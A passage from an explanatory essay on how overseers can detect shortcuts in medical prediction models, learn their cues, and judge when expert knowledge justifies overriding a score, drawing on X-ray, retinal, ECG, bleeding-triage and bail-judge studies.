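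Matching works only for recorded details, and it can make a genuine cue look like a shortcut. If a heart-trace predictor detects how much a patient's heart has aged, comparing only patients of the same age will lower its AUC, even though an ageing heart is dangerous. The drop is still useful because it shows how much of the score repeats facts already in the chart. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a clinician who combines the network's score with the patient's details as if the two were independent. This simulated clinician reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from the image and the details together.

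Researchers can also test whether a known difference between groups is the cue by matching the groups on it before training. Delavari and colleagues' 2025 study of diabetic eye disease used 2,967 retinal images, selected so that the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity and severity of disease. Networks could still tell the sexes apart better than chance, so differences in those three factors probably do not explain the result.

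Masking and filtering can be hard to interpret because the rest of the image may carry the same information. Zech and colleagues found that technicians at each hospital placed a characteristic metal marker in the corner of the X-ray, but covering it would not have hidden the hospital. When they divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a network that first isolated the lungs, but its results still varied with the source of the images. HCPLive reports that networks could tell Black from White infants from images of their retinas, even after researchers had removed the colour, evened out the brightness of the blood vessels and made them all the same width.

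If a network still performs well on filtered images, the images contain usable information, which may be a shortcut or a genuine cue. A drop in performance may only mean that the network was not trained on filtered images. In the mammogram study described earlier, networks could handle blurred images after training on them. A fair test should therefore include a network retrained on the filtered images.

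Reading a network's internal features shows what information is available to it, which is often a great deal. In the hip study, a simple model could identify the scanner from these features with an AUC of 1.00, even though the network had been trained on everyday photographs rather than X-rays. Being able to read a suspected variable from a predictor's features therefore suggests a shortcut only if the variable is easier to read there than in a network that was never trained on the task. The 2026 study of racial encoding described earlier made this comparison for single-disease predictors and found little difference. Failing to read the variable is not conclusive either, since the network may encode it in a form that the simple model cannot detect.

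The most direct evidence comes from changing the suspected cue and leaving everything else alone. DeGrave and colleagues took one X-ray from a COVID-19 patient and one from someone without the disease, and swapped the small text markers that distinguish left from right. The healthy person's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only about four raised the odds more. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 X-rays, raised the odds about 700-fold. These experiments show that the networks used the markers and shoulder position, but the researchers edited only a few images.

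After removing a suspected shortcut, researchers should retrain the predictor and test it again. Zech and colleagues did this by building several training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different mixes of patients. In one set, nearly all of the cases came from Mount Sinai, one of the two hospitals, and in another, both hospitals had the same rate.

| Training set | AUC at the two original hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
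|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia in 9.9% of Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of NIH patients | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Pneumonia in 5% of patients at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |

Removing the shortcut made the network look much worse at the original hospitals and probably made it better in Indiana. If a predictor gets worse everywhere after such a change, the cue may have been genuine. DeGrave and Janizek recommend preventing the problem when collecting the data, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Each hospital should supply cases both with and without the disease, and clinicians should help list likely shortcuts in advance.

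### Turning the cue into something visible

Most of these tests require someone to suspect a particular cue. Researchers often look for candidates with a *saliency map*, which colours each part of an image by how much it influenced the score. According to *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (2026), methods that explain a prediction after the fact, such as these maps, dominate in clinical AI. *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* (2026) recommends them to make sure that a network attends to plausible anatomy and ignores artefacts.

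Heat maps can expose a crude shortcut. In the COVID-19 study, they often highlighted text markers, arrows and the edges of the image. A map that highlights the right organ is much less informative, because it shows where the network found a cue but not what the cue is. Maps for predicting sex from the retina tend to highlight the optic disc and the blood vessels, but they don't show whether the network responds to their size, brightness, number or shape. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* notes that such maps had not made it possible to identify the factors that matter.

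Some saliency maps also fail a more basic test. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained weights with random numbers, which destroys whatever the networks have learned. A map that explains a network should then change completely, but the maps from some popular methods hardly changed. In 2021, Arun and colleagues ran several tests on eight methods, using medical images. They checked, for instance, whether the maps depended on the network's weights and whether two networks trained in the same way produced similar maps. All eight failed at least one test.

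In their 2023 study of male and female eyes, Delavari and colleagues used guided Grad-CAM, one of the methods that failed in 2018, but they treated its maps only as a source of ideas. They also had the network alter retinal images to look more male or more female. From the maps and the altered images, they listed 14 possible differences, then measured all 14 in 100 new images. Nine held up, and five of those held up again when measured in 400 more images.

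The pictures suggested that the optic disc was larger in men. In the first 100 images it was, by 0.71 standard deviations (p < 0.0001), but in the second check, on the next 400, the difference was only 0.12 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Without that check, ophthalmologists might have learned to look for a sex difference that is very small, if it exists at all.

A *counterfactual image* shows how a record would have to change for the predictor to give a different answer. The researchers who found the slur in lead aVL used this approach on heart traces. DeGrave and colleagues trained two networks, one to turn ordinary X-rays into convincing COVID-19 X-rays and the other to turn them back. They penalised the networks if a round trip failed to restore the original image, which discouraged unnecessary changes. The altered images had cloudier lungs, as COVID-19 patients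 often do, but their text markers and borders had also changed.

The COVID-19 predictors usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class, so the alterations must have included most of what the predictors used. The researchers still had to swap the markers separately to find out how much each change mattered.

*Concept extraction* means looking for the cue inside the network. Much of this work uses chess, where anyone can check a move by playing on. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess ideas could be read from the internal features of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that people do not already have.

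They compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with weaker sequences that it had considered. At step *t*, let *z*⁺ₜ be the list of internal numbers for the position in the preferred sequence, and *z*⁻ₜ the list for a weaker one. The researchers looked for a list of weights *v* that satisfies

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

while keeping the sum of the absolute values of the weights as small as possible, so that most of the weights are zero. The result is a candidate concept, a quantity that is at least as high in the good plan as in the bad one throughout. They then checked whether examples of the concept could teach it to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Next they dropped another 27.1% of the remainder because the concepts were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

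The method can find only concepts that correspond to a weighted sum of internal numbers, and it doesn't give them names. The strongest programs may also organise their knowledge in unfamiliar ways. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a network that plays at grandmaster level in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They could read human concepts from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which matter more for its strength.

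Medical imaging has a related problem. Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, in *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* (2026), conclude that automated searches for new signs in the retina favour features with strong contrast and clear outlines. People are most likely to have noticed those features already.

### Teaching people the cue

A cue that people can learn would give the overseer something to check. Two studies measured how much experts improved.

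| Learners | Task | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 ophthalmologists | Pick the male eye from a pair | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| 31 people with no experience of retinal images | Pick the male eye from a pair | 52.0% | 66.2% |
| 4 chess grandmasters | Find AlphaZero's move | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Delavari and colleagues' short lesson on the retinal signs ended with 50 practice pairs. The ophthalmologists scored 74% in practice and 66% once the feedback stopped. Their experience with retinas gave them no advantage over the beginners. The researchers compare this result to an older study of people judging the sex of day-old chicks, which is notoriously difficult. Beginners in that study quickly did as well as professionals once someone had pointed out a simple distinguishing feature.

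The study had no group that practised without hearing about the signs, so it is unclear how much the explanation helped. Practice alone helped the cardiologists in the mortality study little, if at all.

The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. They first tried to solve puzzles built around AlphaZero's concepts, then studied its solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Each stage had only about four puzzles per concept, so the results for individual concepts mean very little. Schut and colleagues point out that the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles could have tested this.

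Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were, and even the researchers had trouble describing them. In one example, most players would continue an attack on the enemy king, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen and regroups on the other side of the board. People can apparently learn something from such examples without being able to put it into words, which is encouraging for cues that have no simple description.

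An overseer who learns cues from a predictor can also learn its shortcuts. A radiologist taught to look for shoulders near the top of the X-ray would agree with the COVID-19 networks more often, but would also make the same mistakes. Before teaching a cue, a hospital should check that the cue predicts the outcome by itself, preferably in patients from elsewhere.

### Measuring what the explanation leaves out

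A visible sign may account for only a small part of what a predictor detects. A simple way to estimate the part is to compare how far each rises above chance:

share captured = (AUC of the visible sign − 0.5) / (AUC of the full predictor − 0.5)

When people choose between one case with the outcome and one without it, their share of correct choices estimates their AUC, so the same formula applies to their results.

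| Visible sign | AUC of the sign | AUC of the full predictor | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells against fat, for survival of colorectal cancer | 0.66 and 0.68 | 0.70 and 0.69 | 80% and 95% |
| Retinal signs of sex, as used by trained ophthalmologists | 0.66 | 0.73 (the researchers' own network) | 70% |
| The same retinal signs | 0.66 | 0.97 (the best network) | 34% |
| Slur in lead aVL, for sudden cardiac death | 0.58 | 0.84 | 24% |

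Ideally, the sign and the predictor would be tested on the same cases, but the two retinal comparisons use different sets of images, so their shares are rough. The shares also depend heavily on the choice of network. The ophthalmologists learned to do most of what a weak network could do, but only about a third of what the best network can do.

A sign can have a high share without explaining most of the variation in the predictor's scores. In the colorectal study, even ten describable features left much of that variation unexplained, but most of the unexplained part was probably of little use for prediction.

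To find out whether the score captures anything important beyond the visible sign, a hospital can compare patients who match on that sign and check whether the score still predicts who dies.

### Whether the overseer needs to understand the cue

Some philosophers think that a predictor's record matters more than an explanation of how it works. Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have long used treatments such as aspirin and lithium because they worked, even when nobody could explain how. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that people can be justified in believing the results of a reliable process even if they cannot follow its steps. Validation, robustness tests and a history of successful use can show that a process is reliable. They added that trustworthy results do not settle what a doctor should do.

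Medical history gives this view some support. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) presents arguments on both sides and describes two cases in which a convincing explanation misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. Doctors also gave patients drugs for irregular heart rhythms after a heart attack, but the drugs increased deaths from these rhythms.

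DeGrave and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their COVID-19 study. They argue that hospitals should not use a predictor until someone has examined what it relies on, because testing at new hospitals may not reveal a shortcut. This is probably the best reply to London, since a predictor's record covers only the conditions in which people have tested it. A network that relies on chest tubes, for example, might have an excellent record and still fail the untreated patients who need it most.

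But checking the network against outcomes in patients without tubes could also reveal that failure. An explanation is useful here because people can use it to decide which patients to check. It cannot replace the check, as the optic disc example showed. And when a cue is hidden, a doctor often cannot judge whether an explanation of it is plausible.

An overseer who knows only that a score is reliable also can't tell whether it already reflects a fact from the chart, such as a weak heart. Identifying the cue might reveal this, but so might checking how often patients with weak hearts die at each level of the score.

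For a decision about one patient, good results on similar patients are more useful than a plausible explanation of the cue. Knowing the cue matters more to whoever approves the predictor and decides when to retest it. If a hospital knew that its predictor relied on a machine's electrical noise, it would retest the predictor before replacing the machine. Otherwise, it has to treat every change in equipment, software or referrals as a possible reason to retest.

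## Testing whether the overseer knows something the predictor does not

An overseer who cannot see the predictor's cue may still know something the predictor does not, such as that a patient fainted last week or that a recent ultrasound showed a strong heart. This information is a reason to override the score only if it helps tell apart patients with the same score.

Let *Y* be 1 for patients who have the outcome and 0 for the rest, let *S* be the predictor's score, and let *E* be the overseer's evidence. An override can help only if, for some score *s* and some evidence *e*,

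P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *E* = *e*) ≠ P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*)

Statisticians call this *conditional dependence*. To check for it, a hospital could split all the patients scored at a 6% risk of death by whether the cardiologist is worried about them. If 6% of each group die, the cardiologist's worry adds nothing to the score, even if it predicts death quite well across the whole hospital.

An overseer can know something the predictor does not and still be much less accurate. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) simulated an outcome that depended on two facts and chance. An algorithm saw only the first fact and made the best possible use of it. An expert saw both facts, but noticed only whether each was above or below average, and also made random errors. The expert's squared error was twice the algorithm's (2.67 against 1.33), yet the expert's predictions contained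 information about the second fact that no algorithm could have got from the first. So the many studies in which formulas beat clinicians do not show whether the clinicians had useful information that the formulas lacked.

### How strong the evidence must be

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the outcome after the overseer considers the evidence:

P(*Y* = 1 | *s*, *e*) = P(*e* | *Y* = 1, *s*) · P(*Y* = 1 | *s*) / P(*e* | *s*)

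The same equation holds for *Y* = 0. Dividing the first by the second removes P(*e* | *s*) and leaves

new odds = old odds × *LR*, where *LR* = P(*e* | *Y* = 1, *s*) / P(*e* | *Y* = 0, *s*)

*LR* is the *likelihood ratio*. It compares how common the evidence is among patients who have the outcome and among patients who don't, counting only patients with the same score. If the predicted risk *p* is well calibrated and the decision threshold is *t*, the overseer should reject a flag only if

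*LR* < [*t* / (1 − *t*)] / [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

To flag a patient the predictor has cleared, the overseer needs evidence with a ratio above the same number. The table shows the results for a 4% threshold, which the sudden-death predictor used.

| Predicted risk | Ratio needed to change the decision |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | Above 8.3 |
| 1% | Above 4.1 |
| 6% | Below 0.65 |
| 20% | Below 0.17 |

In results from the earlier version of that predictor, for example, 6.1% of all flagged recordings preceded a sudden death. Among flagged recordings from patients with a reassuring ultrasound (an ejection fraction above 35%), 4.6% did, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.74. Cancelling a flag at 6.1% risk would require a ratio below 0.64, so a reassuring ultrasound is not enough. If the ratio is the same at every score, a reassuring ultrasound would justify cancelling flags only for patients with a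 predicted risk below about 5.3%.

### What a normal-looking trace is worth

In the earlier example of a cardiologist who read 1,000 heart traces, 42% of the patients who died had a trace that looked normal, compared with 93% of the survivors. Across all patients, a normal reading therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.45 for death.

The predictor flagged 150 patients, of whom 50 died, so the odds of death for a flagged patient were 1 to 2. Of the 50 flagged patients with normal traces, 15 (30%) died. A cardiologist who multiplied the 1 to 2 odds by 0.45 would estimate their risk at only 18%. The correct ratio uses flagged patients only. Among them, 30% of those who died (15 of 50) and 35% of those who survived (35 of 100) had normal traces, which gives a ratio of 0.86.

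The cardiologist mistakenly counts the same evidence twice, since the predictor has already used most of what the cardiologist can see. If the score reflected everything visible in the trace, then among patients with the same score, a normal reading would be equally common in those who die and those who survive. The ratio of those two rates would be 1, and "I see nothing" would be no reason to change the decision. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses this kind of error, in which people misjudge how much their own information overlaps with an AI system's recommendation.

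A normal reading can be much more informative if the predictor misses something visible. Suppose only 3 of the 50 flagged patients with normal traces had died. The ratio would be 0.19, and a normal reading would reduce a flagged patient's risk from 25% to 6%. This could happen if the predictor often responded to something harmless, such as electrical noise, or if it worked from a poorer copy of the record. For instance, the hip-fracture network described earlier used shrunken X-rays, so a radiologist might see a fracture line in the original that the shrinking had erased.

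There is some evidence that expert readings can add to an image-based predictor. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, compared five networks that read chest X-rays with radiologists' written reports. The outcome came from blood tests for heart strain and heart damage, so it did not depend on anyone's reading of the image. They measured

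added value = (best score possible using both sources) − (best score possible using one source)

For all five networks, the reports and the network each added information that the other lacked. But the researchers trained the networks on only 12,228 images, so better networks might leave less for the reports to add. Radiologists also usually know why a doctor ordered an X-ray, which may explain some of the information the reports added.

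### ExpertTest and the bleeding study

Alur, Laine and colleagues designed a test called ExpertTest to find out whether experts use information that a predictor's input lacks. It has five steps:

1. Pair up patients whose inputs are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Count the errors in the experts' actual decisions about these patients.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the two decisions, so that each patient gets the one meant for the other. Then count the errors again.
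4. Repeat step 3 many times, starting from the real decisions each time.
5. Work out how often the shuffled decisions had fewer errors than the real ones, breaking ties at random.

If the experts used only the inputs, the two decisions in a pair would be interchangeable, and shuffling would reduce the errors about as often as it increased them. If shuffling almost never reduces the errors, the experts probably know something that isn't in the inputs.

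The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians decided whether to admit each patient or send them home. Hospitals often use the Glasgow-Blatchford Score for this decision, which adds up points for measures such as blood pressure, pulse and blood test results. An admission counted as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. Sending a patient home counted as an error if the patient died or came back with bleeding within 30 days.

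| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The swaps showed that the physicians knew something the score left out, even though their decisions look slightly worse than the score's. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have produced correct decisions more often and missed only about one more in every hundred patients who needed care.

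| Pairs | Swaps that raised the error | Swaps that lowered the error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 (265 not identical) | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

A swap changes the number of errors only if the two patients had different outcomes and the physicians admitted just one of them. Among the first 500 pairs, only 23 met both conditions. In 21 of these, the physicians had admitted the patient who needed it and sent the other home. If they had known nothing beyond the nine inputs to the score, a result at least this favourable would occur about 3 times in 100,000. The result doesn't depend on how much worse a missed patient is than a needless admission, because each of these swaps either creates one error of each type or removes one of each.

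The study does not establish which facts the physicians used. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse and are not part of the score. The physicians could also see exact blood test values, which the score groups into bands. When the researchers matched patients on the exact values as closely as they could, the result was similar. At 500 pairs, 23 swaps raised the error and 3 lowered it, compared with 21 and 3 when matching on the total score alone.

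Admission may have affected the outcome, which is a weakness of the study. Of two similar patients, one who had an urgent procedure in hospital counted as having needed admission, and one who went home and recovered did not. Emergency physicians decided on admission and other specialists decided on procedures, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The researchers also could not track patients who later went to a different hospital system.

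### When no two cases match

ExpertTest needs patients with nearly identical inputs, and these are hard to find when the input is as detailed as a heart trace, since no two traces are identical. Even when patients were grouped by just the nine rounded inputs to the bleeding score, 2,893 of them fell into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people.

A hospital can get around this by matching patients on the predictor's score. The test then shows whether the overseer adds information beyond this particular predictor's score, which is what matters for overrides, but not whether a better predictor could extract the same information from the trace.

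Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose something in between. They start with a set of models that a hospital could realistically use and look for groups of cases that none of these models can usefully divide. A group *G* is *algorithmically indistinguishable* if, for every model *f* in the set,

|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* in *G*)| ≤ *α*

Here *X* is the input, *α* is a small number, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. Within such a group, every model's predictions are at most weakly related to the outcome *Y*. If an expert's judgement *Ŷ* is clearly related to *Y*, the expert is contributing something that the models lack. The researchers prove that the average squared error of a simple linear formula based on *Ŷ* is then lower in that group than that of any of the models, by at least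 4 · Cov(*Ŷ*, *Y*)² − 2*α*.

They tried this by having eight networks and three radiologists check 500 chest X-rays for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and networks performed about equally well. But on 148 of the X-rays, nearly 30%, all eight networks predicted a collapsed lung, so their predictions could not distinguish the patients who had one from those who did not. The published rates imply the following counts for these X-rays.

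| Reader | Correct on the 106 with a collapsed lung | Correct on the 42 without | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight networks | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

The radiologists' answers contained some information that the networks' answers did not. But letting a radiologist decide these cases would have either added one correct answer or lost nine, depending on the radiologist. When radiologist 1 answered no, the chance of a collapsed lung fell from 72% to 49% (17 of 35). That would be low enough to cancel a flag if the threshold were 50%, but not if it were 4%.

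This study is also weak evidence about hidden cues. The correct answers came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, so the three radiologists may have done well partly because radiologists tend to agree. The three also saw only the X-ray, so the study did not test what a doctor learns from the patient. Results were similar for two of the four other conditions studied, and there were too few cases to be sure about the remaining two.

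### Ways the test can mislead

Poor matches can make experts seem to know more than they do. If two patients' inputs differ, an expert who uses only those inputs may rightly treat the patients differently, and swapping the decisions will then raise the error. Alur, Laine and colleagues simulated 500 cases in which the expert had no private information. When they paired all 500, however poor the match, the test wrongly detected private information every time. A hospital that matches on scores should therefore use narrow bands, because a patient scored at 5% is a poor match for one scored at 20%.

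The test can also miss real expertise if there are too few cases. In another simulation, it needed about 150 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an expert who ordered 60% of the pairs correctly, and about 25 pairs for an expert who ordered 75% correctly. Those figures count only pairs that differ in both outcome and decision, which are uncommon in practice. If flagged patients have a 7% risk and the overseer would dismiss 20% of the flags, only about 4% of pairs would differ in both. The hospital would then need about 7,200 flagged patients to detect the weaker expert and 1,200 to detect the stronger one.

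The hardest problem is that decisions can change outcomes. Suppose a cardiologist correctly senses that certain flagged patients are in danger, and treatment saves them. They then do no worse than the other flagged patients, so the test does not detect the cardiologist's knowledge. Running the predictor for a while without anyone acting on its scores removes only part of the problem, because doctors will still treat the patients they are worried about.

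Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted ExpertTest for college advising at Georgia State University, where advisers try to change how students do. They matched students on administrative records and tested whether each of 20 types of advice was related to grades or to staying enrolled. Five were, and three of those were associated with worse grades. That advice may have done harm, or the advisers may have spotted students in trouble whom the records did not identify. The researchers prove that no one can tell which explanation is right from records, actions and outcomes alone.

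The notes that advisers wrote after meetings mentioned money problems, career goals and personal circumstances, none of which were in the records. In a case similar to one in the notes, an adviser learns that a student has a medical condition that makes long walks impossible, and plans a timetable with classrooms close together. Such notes show what the advisers knew, but they cannot prove that the advice worked.

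### Using the extra information

Even when experts know something the predictor doesn't, the gain from using that knowledge may be small. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) returned to the bleeding patients and sorted them into seven groups that simple decision trees could not divide further. Within these groups, the physicians' decisions were still related to outcomes. But adding those decisions to the predictions reduced the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136 in 724 new patients, a difference that could easily be chance.

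The researchers also considered a policy that left one group of patients to the physicians and decided the other 86% of cases by rule. It caught 97.4% of the patients who needed care and admitted 53.6% of those who did not, compared with 99.7% and 77.0% for the physicians. But admitting everyone with a score above 2 caught 97% and admitted 57% in the full set of patients, so the physicians' knowledge seems to have added little to this policy. Both policies also fall short of the 99% sensitivity specified in guidelines.

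Other studies have had mixed results. *Enhancing the diagnosis of functionally relevant coronary artery disease with machine learning* reports that adding physicians' judgement made a model more accurate. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* found no such benefit when predicting which patients would stop injuring themselves. The model was right 67% of the time, the clinicians 63%, and the two combined 65%.

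In both of these studies, a statistical model combined the judgements. An overseer who is free to override the predictor has to combine the judgements in their head, which may go much worse. Guo and colleagues analysed an experiment in which people tried to spot faked videos. A model's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. After people saw the model's predictions, their judgements still contained only about 30%, so they would have done better to copy the model.

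*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that, in theory, a person can combine their own estimates with a model's in ways that guarantee better decisions on average if the person's errors and the model's are negatively correlated, so that one tends to be too high when the other is too low. A hospital can check for this correlation in past cases if overseers wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model's score.

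### Listing the facts that may justify an override

Most of this testing can happen before anyone is allowed to override the predictor. The hospital first writes down exactly which inputs the predictor receives. For a few months, overseers record their own estimate of each patient's risk, then look at the score and note the reason for any disagreement. Those reasons are the candidates for the list. Many will concern things that records describe badly. *Improving event prediction using general practitioner clinical judgement* notes, for example, that the data behind such tools rarely include disease severity.

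The next question is whether the score might already reflect each fact. For the heart-trace predictor, the candidates might look like this.

| What the cardiologist knows | Could the score already reflect it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The trace looks normal | Almost certainly | Do not override unless counts show a ratio well below 1 |
| The heart is weak on ultrasound | Partly | Count deaths with and without a weak heart at similar scores |
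| The patient fainted last week | Perhaps, if the cause affects the trace | Count deaths with and without fainting at similar scores |
| The patient began a risky drug after the recording | No | Make a new recording |
| The electrodes were in the wrong place | The score is unreliable | Repeat the recording |
| The patient does not want a defibrillator | It is not evidence about risk | Record it as a separate reason for the decision |

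The hospital then estimates a likelihood ratio for each fact that it can count and works out which decisions the fact could change. At a threshold of 4%, a fact with a ratio of 0.5 can cancel a flag only if the predicted risk is below 7.7%. The list should state that limit next to the fact. If two facts often occur together, such as a strong heart on ultrasound and a good result on an exercise test, the hospital should estimate one ratio for the pair, because multiplying their ratios would count the evidence they share twice.

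Some facts, like Meehl's broken leg, come up too rarely to tally. For these, the overseer can write down why the fact changes the risk and why the predictor's input could not reflect it, and a colleague can review the reasoning. Confidence is not a good substitute for written reasoning, since the self-injury study found no evidence that clinicians were more accurate when they were more confident. After a year or two, the hospital can check the outcomes of all these rare overrides together, because it will have too few of each type to judge separately.

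## What happens when people overrule a predictor

A hospital that lets overseers override a predictor will want to know whether their decisions are better than the predictor's. Counting good and bad results can mislead, because people override for different reasons. A cardiologist may think the predictor has misjudged a patient's risk, or may accept the predicted risk but want to act at a lower risk than the hospital's threshold.

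### Comparing at the same rate of action

The invented hospital sorted 1,000 patients by their heart traces, giving 100 of them a 30% risk of dying within a year, 300 an 8% risk and 600 a 1% risk. At a threshold of 20%, the hospital follows up the first 100. Suppose a cautious cardiologist instead follows up 200 patients, of whom 34 die.

| Who chooses | Patients followed up | Deaths among them |
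|---|---|---|
| Predictor, at the hospital's threshold | 100 | 30 |
| Cardiologist | 200 | 34 |
| Predictor, choosing as many as the cardiologist | 200 | 38 |
| Nobody (names drawn at random) | 200 | 12 |

Compared with the first row, the cardiologist found four more of the patients who died and followed up 96 more who survived. That comparison doesn't separate caution in following up more patients from skill in choosing them. If the predictor also chose 200 patients, it would take all those at 30% and 100 of those at 8%, and find 38 of the deaths. The cardiologist found 34, and so chose patients less well than the predictor.

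A cardiologist who wanted more follow-ups but kept to the predictor's ranking would also have found 38, so this comparison would show no loss. Whether 200 follow-ups are better than 100 is a separate question about costs.

### The bail study

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) makes this comparison for bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. The law there lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or getting arrested again before the case ends. An algorithm adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age at first arrest and number of earlier convictions, and recommends detention for about 16% of defendants.

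Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases. They overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. They released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct.

For each judge, the researchers calculated

difference = (misconduct rate among those the judge released) − (misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share)

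The second rate is hard to find because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge kept in jail, and there is no record of what they would have done if released. This is the problem of selective labels. The researchers got around it by using the judges' rotating shifts, which assigned defendants to judges almost at random, so every judge saw a similar mix of people.

Suppose the algorithm would release everyone with a score up to some limit. Judges who released 80% of this group saw a misconduct rate of 15%, and judges who released 90% saw 14.5%. Extending a line through these two points to 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14% if everyone in the group had been released. The researchers repeated this for a series of limits, covering release rates from just under 70% to 100%. For the lowest scores they hardly had to extend the line, because some judge had usually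 released everyone.

Using the rota made the estimate much more precise. Without it, and with only best-case and worst-case assumptions about the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

Angelova and colleagues used the rota to estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points at the release rates the judges had chosen. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. These figures come from the 2023 working paper. In the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025, they report the same split between judges and again find that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

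The comparison with the algorithm is fairly solid. In a more cautious calculation, which extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The share was 91% when the researchers weighted each offence by its cost to society, to account for the possibility that judges might have cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates.

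The comparison with chance is less certain. The 69% has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 97%. The comparison also relies on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if the judges had released everyone. Since the rate among the 83% released was 15.9%, that estimate implies a rate of only about 9% among the detained, which is surprisingly low for a group with many high scores. If the estimate for all defendants were one point higher, well within its margin of error, the rate for the detained would be about 15%.

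### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores and records. Experience, sex, race, political party and a law degree made no clear difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. (The researchers put a judge in that group unless they were at least 90% sure that the judge did worse than the algorithm, so it probably includes some who did slightly worse.)

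The better and weaker judges differed in their use of private information. The researchers built a model of each group that imitated its decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The model of the weaker judges beat the judges themselves, as models of experts usually did in older research on clinical prediction. The better judges beat their model, so they must have been adding something useful that was not among the algorithm's inputs.

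The weaker judges had the same extra facts but used them badly. They were more reluctant to release defendants with no telephone number or with an address in another state, although neither fact helped much in predicting misconduct. They were also more willing to release people whose reports listed a warning sign that did predict misconduct, such as a threat to a witness. They relied more on money bail, while the better judges more often required drug treatment or supervision. When asked what they considered in setting money bail, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic facts such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

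The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing the case of a defendant who had been out on bail and now faced a charge of murder or another serious violent crime. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case provided almost no information about later defendants. A cardiologist who has just lost a patient might react the same way to the next few traces.

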